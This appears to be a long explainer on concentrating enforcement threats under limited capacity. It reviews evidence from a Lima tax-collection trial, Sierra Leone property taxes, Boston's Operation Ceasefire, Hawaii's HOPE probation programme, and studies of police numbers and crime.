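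A random draw could raise just as much money. If all 800 people who can pay do so, the city can use its 100 seizures on the 200 who can't. Anyone else who refused to pay would then have about an even chance of losing $100, so he would pay up to $50 to settle, and 800 payments of $50 make $40,000. The ranked list raises nearly the same sum from 400 people who each pay just under $100. The random draw spreads the burden more evenly, but it can also lead to mass refusal.

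When people differ, the city has to decide who goes at the top. If person *i* owes *D* and has a chance *q* of not paying, and all seizures take the same effort, his score is

(1 − *q*) × *D* / *q*

or the expected payment divided by the expected use of capacity. Someone who owes $1,000 and is as likely as not to pay scores 1,000. Someone who owes $300 and has a 90 per cent chance of paying scores 2,700, so the city should threaten him first, because it will probably get its money and still have the seizure to use on somebody else. Kapon and colleagues prove that in a large population no other scheme can raise more than working down the list in order of this score.

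### Ten rounds of reasoning

Taxpayer number 950 in the example pays only if he trusts nine earlier groups to have reasoned correctly about one another. In laboratory experiments, people rarely get beyond two or three rounds of this reasoning. If every taxpayer manages three, the first 300 pay, the city seizes money from the next 100, and the other 600 escape without paying.

The remedy is to threaten people in successive groups. The city threatens only the first hundred, and once they have paid, it uses the freed capacity to threaten the next hundred. Nobody has to predict what others will do, because the city contacts each person only when he is certain to be pursued if he doesn't pay. Kapon and colleagues call this prioritized iterative enforcement. It also needs a reward for paying early, such as a settlement price that rises each week. Otherwise the people threatened first can safely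 wait until the last day, and the capacity tied up in threatening them never becomes free.

Chassang and colleagues tested the idea online with groups of ten. Each player had 100 points, owed all of them, and could settle for an amount that rose from 89 to 91 points over 45 seconds. The experimenters could collect from only one player per group. When they chose that player at random, 44 per cent of players settled. In theory, telling players their rank should have led all of them to settle, but only 51 per cent did, and the increase from 44 could easily be chance. When players also saw their rank improve as those above them settled, 76 per cent settled. In another version, two players in ten couldn't pay and the experimenters could collect from two. Similar information raised settlement among those who could pay from 47 to 66 per cent.

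So a ranking had little effect until people could see it working. Some players still looked ahead, since 47 per cent of those who had the updated information and settled did so while at least two people were still ahead of them.

### How many people to threaten at once

Players in the experiment could settle in seconds, but taxpayers may need weeks to find the money. Kapon and colleagues use an example to show why this matters. Suppose a city has 500 taxpayers and 50 days, people take ten days to pay, and the city can collect by force from 20 people every ten days. If it threatens 20 people at a time, it can carry out every threat. If all 20 pay each time, the city receives 100 payments in five rounds. If it threatens 50 at a time, the threat is less credible and perhaps only 60 per cent pay, but that is still 30 people a round, or 150 in total. The city can pursue the 20 who refuse in each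 round, so it can still carry out every threat.

The larger batch brings back the risk of swamping on a small scale. If all 50 refused, each would have only a 40 per cent chance of losing his money, and refusing might be the better choice. This can't happen with batches of 20. A discount can make a larger batch safer. Chassang and colleagues consider a city that threatens two people when it can pursue only one. If the other person pays, someone who refuses loses his whole debt. If both refuse, he loses half of it on average. A person who thinks these two cases are equally likely expects to lose three quarters of his debt by refusing, so he will pay that much to settle.

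Setting a deadline involves a similar compromise. Suppose a city can make 100 seizures in 50 days, and 60 per cent of people can pay within ten days while the rest need 25. With a 25-day deadline, the city can threaten 100 people twice, and all 200 pay. With a ten-day deadline, it wastes 40 seizures in the first round on people who would have paid later, and only about 140 people end up paying. But a distant deadline is easy to forget. In Kapon and colleagues' account, a threat is credible only if the damage to the city's reputation from breaking it, multiplied by the chance that anyone notices, is at least as great as the cost of carrying it out. People are more likely to notice a broken threat if it had a clear date in the near future.

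### The trial in Jesús María

The municipality of Jesús María had the least capacity for garnishment, which means taking money from a person's bank account and requires work by lawyers and banks. It could send about 6,000 legal writs a month but issue only about 400 garnishment orders. It usually notified everyone in arrears, sent writs to most of them, waited, and then garnished some of those who still hadn't paid. It tended to start with the largest debts but didn't tell anyone what sequence it followed.

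From April to September 2021 it kept this practice for a random half of the people in arrears and ranked the other half by their scores. The economists knew what each person owed and estimated the chance of payment from the previous two years' records. Each week the 400 highest-ranked people who still owed at least half of their tax went into a top group, which had an average of six weeks to pay before garnishment. The next 400 had twelve weeks and a warning that they could move up at any time. Everyone else learned what they owed and that they might move up, but got no date.

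Half the garnishment capacity came to about 300 orders in six weeks, so if more than three quarters of the top group had refused to pay, the municipality would have had to break promises. Of the 805 people in that group for first-quarter debts, 371 missed their deadline. The municipality garnished 353 of them, or 95 per cent, though on average 19 days late. It had so much capacity left that in June it enlarged the top group to 600.

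| Measured over five months | Usual practice | Ranked batches |
|---|---|---|
| Taxpayers | 6,728 | 6,704 |
| Notified | 4,314 | 1,573 |
| Received a writ | 3,620 | 1,306 |
| Garnished | 531 | 533 |

The municipality collected 9.2 per cent more from the ranked half than from the other half, with almost the same number of garnishments. A few large payments could distort this figure, since the 500 largest taxpayers account for 42 per cent of the tax due in the district. Kapon and colleagues also estimated the gain with a statistical model based on whether people paid each week rather than how much they paid. This estimate was 7.5 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from 3.9 to 10.5.

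Other measurements suggest that the threats themselves had an effect. People in the first top group paid sooner than comparable people in the other half, even in the early weeks, before the municipality had acted against anyone. They also seem to have remembered the threat in the second quarter, when they owed less than people with similarly high scores who had not been in the top group. The difference was about 24 per cent of their first-quarter debt.

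The comparison is probably unfair to the ranked batches. They took less work, so staff with time to spare helped with the other half, and the municipality could send out more writs there. Chassang, Del Carpio and Kapon (2021) registered the trial as *Using Divide-and-Conquer to Improve the Effectiveness of Tax Collection*, with the amount collected and the time and resources spent as the main outcomes. They did not commit to a method of analysis because they couldn't foresee the logistics. That leaves more room for choices made after seeing the data, although the 9.2 per cent is a simple comparison of totals.

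### What other policies might have raised

The economists also used their model to simulate policies that the municipality had not tried. All the figures in this table, including those for the trial, are simulated.

| Policy | Extra revenue | 95% interval | Garnishments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial as carried out | 7.5% | 3.9 to 10.5% | 557 |
| Six-week deadline, strictly enforced | 1.8% | −1.1 to 4.6% | 536 |
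| Eight-week deadline | 5.9% | 2.5 to 9.0% | 552 |
| Eight weeks, and as many writs as in usual practice | 10.8% | 7.3 to 13.9% | 547 |
| The same, ranked by amount owed | 12.3% | 8.6 to 15.5% | 595 |
| Policy the municipality adopted | 11.3% | 7.8 to 14.5% | 641 |

If the municipality had followed its original plan and garnished people promptly after six weeks, it would have used orders on many who were about to pay, and the gain would have been hard to distinguish from zero. Its delays seem to have helped. But the model assumes that people keep reacting to the letters in the same way, and taxpayers who learned that garnishment came after nine weeks instead of six might not hurry next time.

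After the trial, the municipality adopted a simpler policy. It ranks people by the amount they owe and threatens 500 of them, then another 500 seven weeks later, giving each group seven weeks to pay. This policy raises only slightly less revenue than the more elaborate schemes, but it requires about a fifth more garnishments than the municipality's usual practice, so part of its advantage over that practice may come from using more capacity.

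### Threats that the municipality rarely carried out

In the model, a writ raised a person's chance of making a payment in a given week by 3.3 percentage points, nearly as much as a place in the top group, which raised it by 3.6. Yet under the usual practice the municipality garnished only 31 per cent of those who had received a writ by mid-July and didn't pay voluntarily, compared with more than 97 per cent in the ranked half.

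The theory has trouble explaining this. The average first-quarter debt was about $94. Garnishment took the debt, a further tenth of it and about $35 in costs, for a total of $138. At a 31 per cent risk, the expected loss was about $43, less than half the debt itself. Some people may have feared being listed with a credit agency, or expected the municipality to catch up with them eventually. Kapon and colleagues think taxpayers may not have learned how seldom writs led to anything. If so, the municipality was still benefiting from a fear that its capacity didn't justify, and swamping begins only when such a fear wears off.

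Elsewhere, threats have lost their credibility. In *Paying for power*, Burlig and Sudarshan (2026) studied 30,000 households with large unpaid electricity bills in Madhya Pradesh, India, where the state's utilities recovered only 60 cents for every dollar of power supplied. Households' response to a threat depended on who delivered it, and legal threats had no effect when they came from local linesmen, who had a history of ignoring unpaid bills. A priority order would presumably fail there too, at least until the utilities had cut off enough of the households at the top of the list for others to believe the threat.

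### Did the ranking matter?

The letters to the lower groups did not work as the theory predicts. People in the second group, who could expect to move up soon, paid hardly any faster than people under the usual practice. People in the third group paid more slowly, presumably because the letter led them to think they were safe for now. Kapon and colleagues now advise dropping the second group, sending everyone outside the top group an ordinary reminder, and garnishing a few of them anyway.

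This is quite different from the original idea, in which everyone knows his rank and the people further down pay because they expect enforcement to reach them. In Jesús María, a credible threat worked when it was made to a few hundred people at a time. The city needs a ranking to choose them, but it may do better not to disclose the lower part of the list.

The trial also didn't record a jump from one equilibrium to the other. Jesús María collected most of its taxes before the trial, and at the end of 2020 only 12 per cent of property taxes and 24 per cent of the related charges were overdue. One might expect a gain of 7 to 9 per cent from using garnishments more efficiently, with or without a tipping point. The simulations can't show whether there was one, because each simulated taxpayer reacts only to his own letters and writs, not to what others do. The trial is good evidence that concentrating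 threats helps a city collect more tax with the same enforcement capacity, but it doesn't show that doing so could end mass refusal.

The city also has to explain why one taxpayer gets a six-week deadline when a neighbour who owes the same gets none. The score is an awkward explanation, because it can put a reliable person with a small debt ahead of an unreliable one with a large debt. If the score depends on past payments, it also gives people a reason to look unreliable, so the economists left payment history out for about half of the taxpayers. In Jesús María, larger debtors were more likely to pay, so the ranking mostly put large debts first and shifted the burden towards those who owed more. Ranking by debt alone is easier to defend, and in the simulations it costs the city no revenue.

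### Kenema and Freetown

Nobody seems to have repeated the Lima trial in a place where most people refuse to pay. The nearest test is in Kenema, a city in Sierra Leone where the tax on more than two thirds of properties was still unpaid at the end of 2024. *Unlocking Tax Compliance* (Guzmán Lizardo, Meriggi and Prichard, 2025) describes how the city council sent notices to 3,094 randomly selected defaulters and pursued those who didn't pay in stages, summoning 1,860 of them to courts led by traditional chiefs. By the time the courts opened, 932 still hadn't paid, and only 78 of those turned up. The rest faced seizure of small possessions worth about as much as the tax.

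Of the defaulters the council pursued, 68 per cent paid, against 14.6 per cent of those it left alone. That is a far larger effect than in Lima, but the council was adding enforcement where there had been very little, and it didn't announce a ranking. Pursuing all the defaulters around a property owner, rather than none, also made that owner at most 10.6 percentage points more likely to pay. Since being pursued raised a defaulter's own chance of paying by about 53 points, this suggests that every five extra payments in a neighbourhood led to roughly one more. This effect adds usefully to that of enforcement but is too weak for payment to spread by itself.

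Sierra Leone is now extending the Kenema approach to its capital, Freetown, with help from the research network J-PAL. According to J-PAL's *Scaling Credible Property Tax Enforcement to Unlock Urban Service Delivery*, the councils will focus on people with larger tax bills and work in "manageable waves", so that they can reliably carry out their threats.

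## Concentrated threats against gangs in Boston and probationers in Hawaii

In the 1990s Boston had much the same problem with killings that Lima had with unpaid taxes, because its police and their partner agencies could put heavy pressure on only three or four of the city's 61 gangs at a time. Under Operation Ceasefire, which began in 1996, they concentrated on gangs that were shooting and warned the others that they would get the same treatment if they started. Criminologists call this approach focused deterrence. The authorities identify the few people who commit much of a particular crime, warn them face to face, use every legal means against those who continue, and offer help to those who want to stop.

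### Sixty-one gangs and a few crackdowns

Boston had 22 homicide victims aged 24 or under in 1987 and 73 in 1990. From 1991 to 1995, it averaged 44 a year. *Reducing Gun Violence* (Kennedy, Braga and colleagues, 2001) quotes a police commander who remembered responding to six or seven shootings a night and running from one crime scene to the next.

In 1995 Harvard researchers David Kennedy, Anthony Braga and Anne Piehl formed a working group with police, probation officers, prosecutors and social workers. They used the members' street knowledge to count 61 gangs with about 1,300 members, less than 1 per cent of the city's young people. At least 60 per cent of the killings they examined were connected to gangs, and most of those arose from long-running feuds, not the drug trade.

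The group took its method from an earlier police operation on Wendover Street. For three months, officers had enforced every law they could against one gang, including those on drug dealing, public drinking and car registration. They told its members that the crackdown was because of the shootings and would end when the shootings did. The shootings stopped, and some members carried their guns to the police in paper bags.

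But an operation like this took so much work that the group could run only three or four at once. If all 61 gangs had been shooting, each would have had at best about one chance in 15 of being a target at any given time. So the group planned to use dynamic concentration, starting with two gangs that were fighting each other. Once they stopped, it would promise to return if they started again, then move on to their other rivals, working its way across a map of the city's feuds.

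The first full test targeted the Vamp Hill Kings, a gang whose members were killing one another. From March 1996, police disrupted the gang's drug trade, probation officers visited its leaders at home, and the juvenile authorities locked up four members. The working group decided to act before explaining why, because nobody yet had reason to believe its threats. In May, once the violence had subsided, it brought about a dozen members to a courthouse and told them that any gang that turned violent would get the same response.

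The speakers forbade only violence. Police would go on enforcing the drug laws as usual, so a gang could not earn permission to deal by giving up violence. The speakers described the case of Freddie Cardoza, a gang member with a long record who got almost 20 years in federal prison after police caught him with a single bullet. City social workers offered jobs, a way back into school and protection from enemies. Because the response to a shooting would fall on the whole gang, a member who made his living from drugs had a reason to restrain a friend who wanted to shoot someone.

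Another gang, the Intervale Posse, ignored repeated warnings, and in August police and federal agents arrested 23 of its members. After that, the working group never had to crack down on the city's gangs one by one. Warnings were enough for about a year, until a violent new gang appeared. Members of other gangs reported it to the authorities, complaining that it would "ruin it for everybody".

In Lima the municipality decided who came first on its list, whereas a Boston gang put itself first by shooting while the others were quiet. The group could keep its promise if up to three or four gangs did this at once, but not if ten had. The promise was therefore better suited to maintaining calm than to reducing widespread violence, and it could not have started working without the crackdowns.

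### How much of the fall did Ceasefire cause?

Braga, Kennedy and Piehl evaluated their own project with a fourth researcher, Elin Waring. They compared the period from January 1991 to May 1996 with the two years that followed. Youth homicides fell by 63 per cent, from an average of 3.5 a month to 1.3. Gun assaults across the city fell by 25 per cent and calls reporting gunshots by 32 per cent. The results changed little when the researchers adjusted for employment, the number of young people, killings of older people and drug arrests.

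The researchers had no control group within Boston, because the threats were meant to reach every gang. So they looked at 39 large American cities and 29 in New England. Only four cities, including Boston, showed a significant change in youth homicide in June 1996. Killings rose in one of the other three, and in the remaining two the decline had begun months earlier.

Some rival explanations for the fall in killings are weak. Joint patrols by police and probation officers and the work of a group of local clergy both began in 1992, but killings did not fall over the next four years. Ceasefire also included a campaign against gun traffickers, but most of the trafficking cases came after the fall in killings, and the gangs still had most of their guns.

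Other criminologists doubted that Ceasefire deserved so much of the credit. *Focused deterrence strategies effects on crime* (Braga, Weisburd and Turchan, 2019) lists Fagan and Rosenfeld among the sceptics and quotes Franklin Zimring's view that Ceasefire was more a theory than a proven strategy. The US National Research Council found the evidence linking the programme to the fall "compelling", but could not say how much of the fall it had caused. Violence was declining in many American cities, and several causes may have combined in ways that the adjustments missed.

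The statistical break came in June, just after the meeting with the Kings, but Kennedy and colleagues describe the Intervale arrests in late August as the turning point. There were only three or four killings a month before the decline, so we can hardly tell from the figures which event mattered.

Boston revived Ceasefire in the mid-2000s, and this time the evaluators compared the gangs it targeted with similar gangs it did not target. Shootings involving the targeted gangs fell by 31 per cent relative to the others. This figure covers shootings by and against particular gangs, while the earlier 63 per cent covers killings across the city, so it does not directly correct the earlier one. But the later comparison is more convincing, and I expect the true effect of a programme like this to be closer to a third than to two thirds.

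### Twenty-four evaluations

Braga and colleagues' review covers 24 evaluations of focused deterrence, 23 of them from the United States. Twelve evaluated programmes aimed at gangs, nine at street drug markets and three at individual repeat offenders. Nineteen reported at least one significant fall in crime, but none had assigned people or places to the programme at random. The reviewers expressed each result as a standardised effect size, the difference between the groups in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

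| Evaluations | Average effect size |
|---|---|
| All 24 | 0.38 |
| Gangs | 0.66 |
| Repeat offenders | 0.20 |
| Drug markets | 0.09 |
| Weaker comparison or none | 0.70 |
| Matched comparison | 0.19 |
| All, adjusted for probable unpublished studies | 0.22 |

The effect was more than three times as large in the weaker designs as in those that compared the targets with closely matched people or places. Gang programmes may therefore appear more effective than drug-market programmes partly because nine of the twelve gang evaluations used the weaker designs, compared with three of the nine on drug markets.

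The three gang evaluations with matched comparisons still found reductions. Besides the 31 per cent reduction in Boston, people in targeted Chicago gangs were 32 per cent less likely to be shot, but the fall in all shootings involving those gangs was smaller and only marginally significant. In Los Angeles, violent crime fell in the targeted area despite a police corruption scandal that disrupted the programme. Braga helped design the original Ceasefire and co-wrote at least four of the evaluations under review, but the review reports the weaker results plainly.

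If focused deterrence tips a city from one equilibrium to another, the improvement should last. In Kansas City it faded. Homicide was 40 per cent lower after one month, 34 per cent lower after three and 29 per cent lower after six, with no significant difference after twelve. Killings in Boston stayed low for at least three years, but the city had to revive the programme about a decade after it began.

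The reviewers stopped searching for studies in October 2015. They mention one later randomised trial, in which probationers and parolees who attended a warning meeting were less likely to be arrested over the next 17 months. That trial studied individuals. A trial with gangs is harder because a threat against one gang is meant to frighten the others.

### A few days in jail for every failed test

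Probation lets an offender stay out of prison on certain conditions, such as not taking drugs. Hawken and Kleiman argue in *Managing Drug Involved Probationers with Swift and Certain Sanctions* (2009) that ordinary probation is prone to swamping, because officers can't report every violation and courts can't deal with every report. A probationer might fail test after test without consequence and then go to prison for months or years.

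In October 2004 Judge Steven Alm began a different system, called HOPE, on the Hawaiian island of Oahu. Probationers first receive a warning in open court. They then phone a hotline to find out whether they have to take a drug test that day, and at first they take about six tests a month. Anyone who fails a test has a hearing, usually within 72 hours, and normally spends a few days in jail. Further violations bring longer stays. Only those who keep failing have to enter drug treatment, which leaves more places for the people who need them.

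HOPE also reduced the time and jail space needed for each punishment. Probation officers replaced a report several pages long with a two-page form, and the average hearing took less than seven minutes. At first, judges imposed jail stays of varying lengths, but longer stays reduced drug use no more than shorter ones, so judges could keep them short.

The programme began with 35 people and grew to more than 1,500 in about four years. Hawken and Kleiman say that it has to start small because the authorities cannot punish every violation until most participants have stopped committing them. According to the Office of Justice Programs, part of the US Department of Justice, the share of failed tests fell from 49.3 to 6.5 per cent among 685 people who had spent at least three months in HOPE.

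Suppose everyone takes six tests a month and each failure leads to a seven-minute hearing. At the earlier failure rate, 35 people fail about 100 tests a month, which takes 12 hours of court time. At the same rate, 1,500 people would fail about 4,400 tests, which would take more than 500 hours. At the later rate, those 1,500 people would fail fewer than 600 tests, which would take less than 70 hours. Enrolling everybody on the first day would probably have swamped the court.

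In the pilot, 48 per cent of participants missed or failed a test at least once in their first year, but only about 15 per cent did so at least four times. Hawken and Kleiman then ran a randomised trial with probationers under several judges. HOPE cut re-arrests and probation revocations by more than half, according to Straight Talk on Evidence, a website that reviews trials of social programmes. The National Institute of Justice, the Justice Department's research agency, reports that HOPE probationers received an average of 138 days of incarceration, compared with 267 for those on ordinary probation. The programme spread to 28 states.

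### The same programme in four other places

Hawken and Kleiman had warned that a less skilful version of the Hawaii programme might not work as well. The agencies on Oahu had to provide instant drug tests, judges and lawyers at short notice, jail places, and officers ready to arrest anyone who failed to appear. Hawaii's probation officers were also unusually well trained.

The federal government then paid for a larger trial in Arkansas, Massachusetts, Oregon and Texas, which randomly assigned 1,504 people to HOPE or ordinary probation. HOPE offered no advantage, according to the National Institute of Justice's *Rigorous Multi-Site Evaluation Finds HOPE Probation Model Offers No Advantage* (2018).

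| Outcome | HOPE | Ordinary probation |
|---|---|---|
| Any probation violation | 89% | 82% |
| Missed a visit to the probation officer | 30% | 44% |
| Re-arrest | 40% | 44% |
| Probation revoked | 25% | 22% |
| New conviction | 28% | 26% |

HOPE made people more likely to keep appointments and pay their fines, but it cost more and did not reduce arrests, revocations or convictions overall. CrimeSolutions, the Justice Department's database of programme ratings, classes it as "Ineffective".

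HOPE's defenders point out that its probationers were less likely to fail a drug test after 12 months. In *Still HOPEful*, Humphreys and Kilmer (2020) object that the main article on the trial left out this outcome, even though the researchers had registered it in advance and it had improved significantly. (Kilmer worked with Kleiman on the swamping model.) But only 149 people took the test, and less drug use did not lead to fewer convictions.

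Humphreys and Kilmer also argue that some results depended on how well each site ran the programme. CrimeSolutions reports that every site met a basic standard on at least nine of eleven elements, but that some did not hold hearings quickly or limit HOPE to people at medium or high risk. Arrests fell significantly in Arkansas and Texas, though new convictions rose in Arkansas. Picking out the successful sites afterwards is risky because whether a site looks successful can depend on the measure used.

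The final report, *Evaluation of the Honest Opportunity Probation With Enforcement Demonstration Field Experiment* (2018), notes that results were much the same at the four sites even though ordinary probation differed between them. This weakens another possible defence of HOPE, that it helps only where ordinary probation is lax. The researchers did still advise other places to consider how their existing probation works.

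Swamping depends as much on the number of violations as on the number of arrests. HOPE probationers in the four sites committed 3,770 known violations, or about five each, compared with about four each on ordinary probation. More frequent testing uncovers more violations, so HOPE probationers did not necessarily behave worse, but officials had to respond to each violation. On Oahu, punishment became rarer once people believed it was certain, which freed capacity to take on more probationers. If violations stay high, a programme has no spare capacity to grow. Some probationers in the four sites may have been like the commuters who gain so much from parking illegally that even a certain ticket doesn't stop them.

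### From Lynn to Lawrence

In one earlier case, officers did move on from a place they had brought under control. In 1983, according to Kleiman's *Crackdowns*, the district attorney of Essex County, Massachusetts, had six state drug officers for 750,000 people. He sent all six to Lynn instead of spreading them across the county. Dealers there were selling heroin openly a few blocks from the business district. The six officers and one local detective made 140 arrests in ten months, and the open market largely disappeared. The state officers then moved gradually to a larger heroin market in Lawrence, at the other end of the county.

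| Average reported crimes per month | Lynn before | Lynn after | Lawrence before | Lawrence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burglaries | 256 | 165 | 126 | 163 |
| Robberies | 22 | 16 | 13 | 19 |
| Homicides, rapes and serious assaults | 89 | 22 | 27 | 17 |

Lynn's results were probably weaker than they look. Burglary fell by 36 per cent, but Lynn's share of the burglaries in Massachusetts cities of similar size fell by only 13 per cent, so most of the decline was also occurring in those other cities. It is hard to attribute a three-quarters fall in violent crime to seven officers. Kleiman's analysis allowed for chance, the seasons and a return to normal after a bad period, but a change in how police recorded assaults could have produced a similar drop.

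In Lawrence, the officers cleared the most blatant dealing from one housing project, but the wider heroin trade shrank much less than in Lynn. Burglaries and robberies rose, but not by a statistically significant amount. Kleiman's explanation, an early version of the swamping idea, is that the effort in Lawrence may have been too small to start the market shrinking. Lynn had about one officer for every 75 heroin users, and Lawrence had one for every 150.

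Kleiman thought it was too early to conclude that this ratio explained the difference in results, and there were many other possible explanations. Lawrence's market was more spread out, local support was weaker, and a wholesale cocaine trade took up police time. The officers there relied more on search warrants and less on watching for street sales. Users could also buy heroin in Lowell, a few miles away in another county. The comparison is consistent with a tipping point, but two cities are too few to establish that one exists.

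Lynn also freed less police capacity than the parking lot would suggest. City police replaced the state officers as they left, and four years after the crackdown began the unit still had four to six officers, down from seven at the start. Arrests had fallen sharply, so a smaller unit might have been enough, but nobody tested that.

A much larger crackdown on Manhattan's Lower East Side had the same difficulty. It began in January 1984 as a 60-day project. Police made about 65 arrests a day at first, but soon fewer than 20. Two years later the crackdown was still running at nearly full strength because residents resisted attempts to reduce it. The number of people convicted of drug felonies in Manhattan hardly changed in the first year. The extra police had apparently filled the courts with cases from the Lower East Side at the expense of cases from other neighbourhoods.

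### Do these programmes test dynamic concentration?

A proper test would hold capacity fixed and check whether the first group relapsed once most of that capacity had moved to the second. Boston planned to shift capacity this way but never had to. HOPE added new probationers as earlier ones began to comply, but it also gained judges and spent about $1,400 more per person each year than ordinary probation. In Essex County, the officers moved out of Lynn but failed to repeat their success, and other officers replaced them in Lynn.

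The programmes also changed several things at once. Ceasefire combined threats with jobs, mediation and appeals from clergy, and Braga and colleagues admit that most evaluations can't isolate the effect of each part. Fairness may also have mattered. One HOPE probationer, interviewed in jail, said, "You know where you stand," and called Judge Alm tough but fair.

Boston's gangs had a further reason to stop shooting. Many members carried guns because they feared other gangs, so each shooting made the next more likely. Kennedy and colleagues hoped that after a quiet spell, violence would not return by itself. Evidence from Los Angeles offers some support for this, since crime fell slightly more among four gangs that the authorities had left alone than among the two rival gangs they targeted. Mutual fear can produce either a violent or a peaceful equilibrium even if the police have unlimited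 capacity, so a sudden and lasting fall in killings is not in itself evidence of swamping.

The HOPE trials avoid that problem, but they do not test whether a growing number of violators lowers everyone's risk. They assigned individuals at random, and those in HOPE faced near-certain punishment however many others broke the rules. The trials therefore test whether certainty deters people, which is one of the two conditions for swamping. It did in Hawaii but mostly did not in the four other places. To test the effect of numbers, researchers would have to randomise whole courts or caseloads, give them the same staff but different numbers of probationers, and see whether violations rise sharply in the crowded ones.

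## Police numbers and crime, and the English riots of 2011

The probation trials changed the certainty of punishment for individuals. Nobody has randomly varied police numbers across whole cities, so economists have studied times when something other than crime changed the number of officers. We can use their results to roughly estimate *e*, the percentage by which violations fall when the risk of punishment rises by one per cent, and from that how far an ordinary city is from a tipping point. In the English riots of August 2011, violations outgrew police capacity within days.

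### Why places with more police have more crime

In England and Wales in 2005–06, a police force with 10 per cent more officers per head than another typically had about 8 per cent more crime. *Panic on the Streets of London* (Draca, Machin and Witt, 2008) uses this figure, calculated from 42 forces, to show why such comparisons mislead. Areas with a lot of crime hire a lot of police, which can hide any effect the police have. *Do Police Reduce Crime?* (Di Tella and Schargrodsky, 2004) cites a 1988 survey of 22 studies, 18 of which found that more police went with more crime or made no difference.

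Following one city over time doesn't show how police numbers affect crime, since a city may hire officers because its crime is rising. A natural experiment can show this by comparing a place where an outside event changed police numbers, for reasons unrelated to crime, with a similar place where they didn't change. Good natural experiments are hard to find. In 1997 the economist Steven Levitt used the timing of elections, because politicians tend to hire police before them, and found that police reduce violent crime. Justin McCrary then discovered a computational error in Levitt's analysis, and the corrected effect was not statistically significant.

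### Police deployed after terrorist attacks

On 18 July 1994 a bomb destroyed the main Jewish centre in Buenos Aires and killed 85 people. A week later the Argentine government posted round-the-clock guards at more than 270 Jewish and Muslim institutions. It chose the sites because terrorists might attack them, not because thieves were active there.

Di Tella and Schargrodsky compared car thefts on 876 blocks in three neighbourhoods before and after the guards arrived. Blocks more than two blocks from a guarded building averaged 0.108 thefts a month from August to December. Relative to those blocks, the guards reduced theft on their own blocks by 0.081 a month, or 75 per cent. They had no detectable effect one block away, except in August, when theft fell there too. The economists suspect thieves needed time to realise that the guards never left their posts.

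One of the neighbourhoods had about 0.31 officers per block at any moment before the attack, so a permanent guard raised police presence by about 223 per cent. Dividing the 75 per cent fall in car theft by this increase gives an elasticity of car theft to police of −0.33. If only 60 per cent of the original officers were on patrol, the increase was larger and the elasticity is −0.17.

The guards may only have moved the thefts elsewhere. In *Do Police Reduce Crime?*, a re-analysis with the same title as the original paper, Donohue, Ho and Leahy split the unguarded blocks into those within three blocks of a guarded building and those further away. Theft rose on the nearer blocks, while the guarded and distant blocks were indistinguishable. The government had also banned parking outside protected buildings, which left fewer cars to steal there. Donohue and colleagues don't think the data allow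 a firm conclusion either way.

The London study covers a larger area and uses records of the hours officers worked. After the bombings of 7 July 2005, police increased their presence in five central boroughs for six weeks. Police hours per resident there rose by 34.6 per cent relative to the rest of the city, mostly through overtime, so the other boroughs lost no cover. Crime fell by 11.1 per cent on the same comparison, an elasticity of about −0.32. In the published version, Draca, Machin and Witt (2011) put the elasticity between −0.3 and −0.4. Theft, robbery and violence fell, but burglary and vandalism, which happen more often at night or in residential streets, did not.

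The bombings may also have kept potential victims away from the centre. Draca and colleagues reply that crime there was significantly low for six consecutive weeks only once in the year, during the weeks of extra policing. The estimated fall in crime is half as large, but still significant, if each borough is allowed its own underlying trend.

Crime in central London went back to normal once the extra officers left. If six weeks of heavier policing had tipped the area from a high-crime equilibrium to a low one, crime should have stayed low.

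### Grants to hire police

A six-week surge is a poor guide to the effect of hiring more officers permanently. In 2009 the US government spent $1 billion on grants to local police forces as part of its response to the recession. It scored the applications and funded those above a cutoff, so some cities narrowly won a grant and others narrowly missed one.

Mello (2018), in *More COPS, Less Crime*, studied 4,327 cities and towns from 2004 to 2014. Those that won grants and those that lost had similar trends beforehand. Afterwards the winners' police forces grew by 3.2 per cent relative to the losers', and crime, weighted by its cost to victims, fell by 3.5 per cent. Mello estimates the elasticity of crime with respect to police at −1.17, more than three times the London figure. It was about −1.4 in cities where unemployment had risen most and −0.7 where it had risen least. Mello suggests that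 the worst-hit cities had been employing too few officers. Swamping would also make extra police more valuable where forces were most stretched, but Mello did not test that.

Two other studies of the same programme found that police reduce crime, but their estimates of the effect differ. According to Mello, Weisburst found elasticities of −1.28 for violent crime and −0.73 for property crime. Cook and colleagues, who compared cities close to the cutoff, found −4.4 and −1.7, but with a large margin of error.

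### Counting the officers correctly

Bad data explain part of the disagreement with older studies. The FBI's figures show New York with 37,240 officers in 2002, 28,614 in 2003 and 35,513 in 2004, but the city's records put the 2003 figure at 36,700. Chalfin and McCrary (2015), in *Are U.S. Cities Underpoliced?*, use this example to show how errors hide the effect of police. New York appeared to lose nearly a quarter of its force in a year, and if crime didn't jump, a statistician relying on the FBI's figures would conclude that police hardly matter.

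They compared the FBI's figures with a separate count by the Census Bureau. The two agree closely on each force's size, but poorly on how much it changes from one year to the next. If the two sets of errors are independent, only real changes will tend to appear in both counts, so researchers can use one to correct the other. For American cities between 1960 and 2010, the correction made the estimates about five times as large. The elasticity was −0.67 for murder, −0.34 for violent crime and −0.17 for property crime. The murder estimate was still imprecise, with a margin of error from −0.19 to −1.15.

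This method corrects the counts but does not remove the influence of crime on hiring. Chalfin and McCrary found that adding controls for the local economy, demographics and the arrival of crack cocaine hardly changed the results. If cities still hire in response to crime, the true effect of police is probably larger than Chalfin and McCrary's estimate.

Chalfin, Hansen and colleagues (2022), in *Police Force Size and Civilian Race*, used both the correction and the hiring grants to study 242 cities between 1981 and 2018. By either method, cities prevented one homicide for every 10 to 17 officers they hired, and the elasticity of serious crime was about −1.1. Per capita, homicide fell twice as much for Black residents as for white residents. But each new officer also led to 7 to 22 more arrests a year for minor offences, and the increase in arrests for drug possession and liquor violations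 was 2.5 to 3 times larger for Black residents.

### When the police disappear

In February 2003 Oregon laid off 35 per cent of its highway troopers because of budget cuts. DeAngelo and Hansen (2014), in *Life and Death in the Fast Lane*, found that traffic citations fell sharply and that road deaths and injuries rose significantly. They estimate that the state could have prevented one death for every $309,000 it spent on troopers. The layoffs show that drivers respond to enforcement, but not whether bad driving then spread because each offender was less likely to be punished among so many others.

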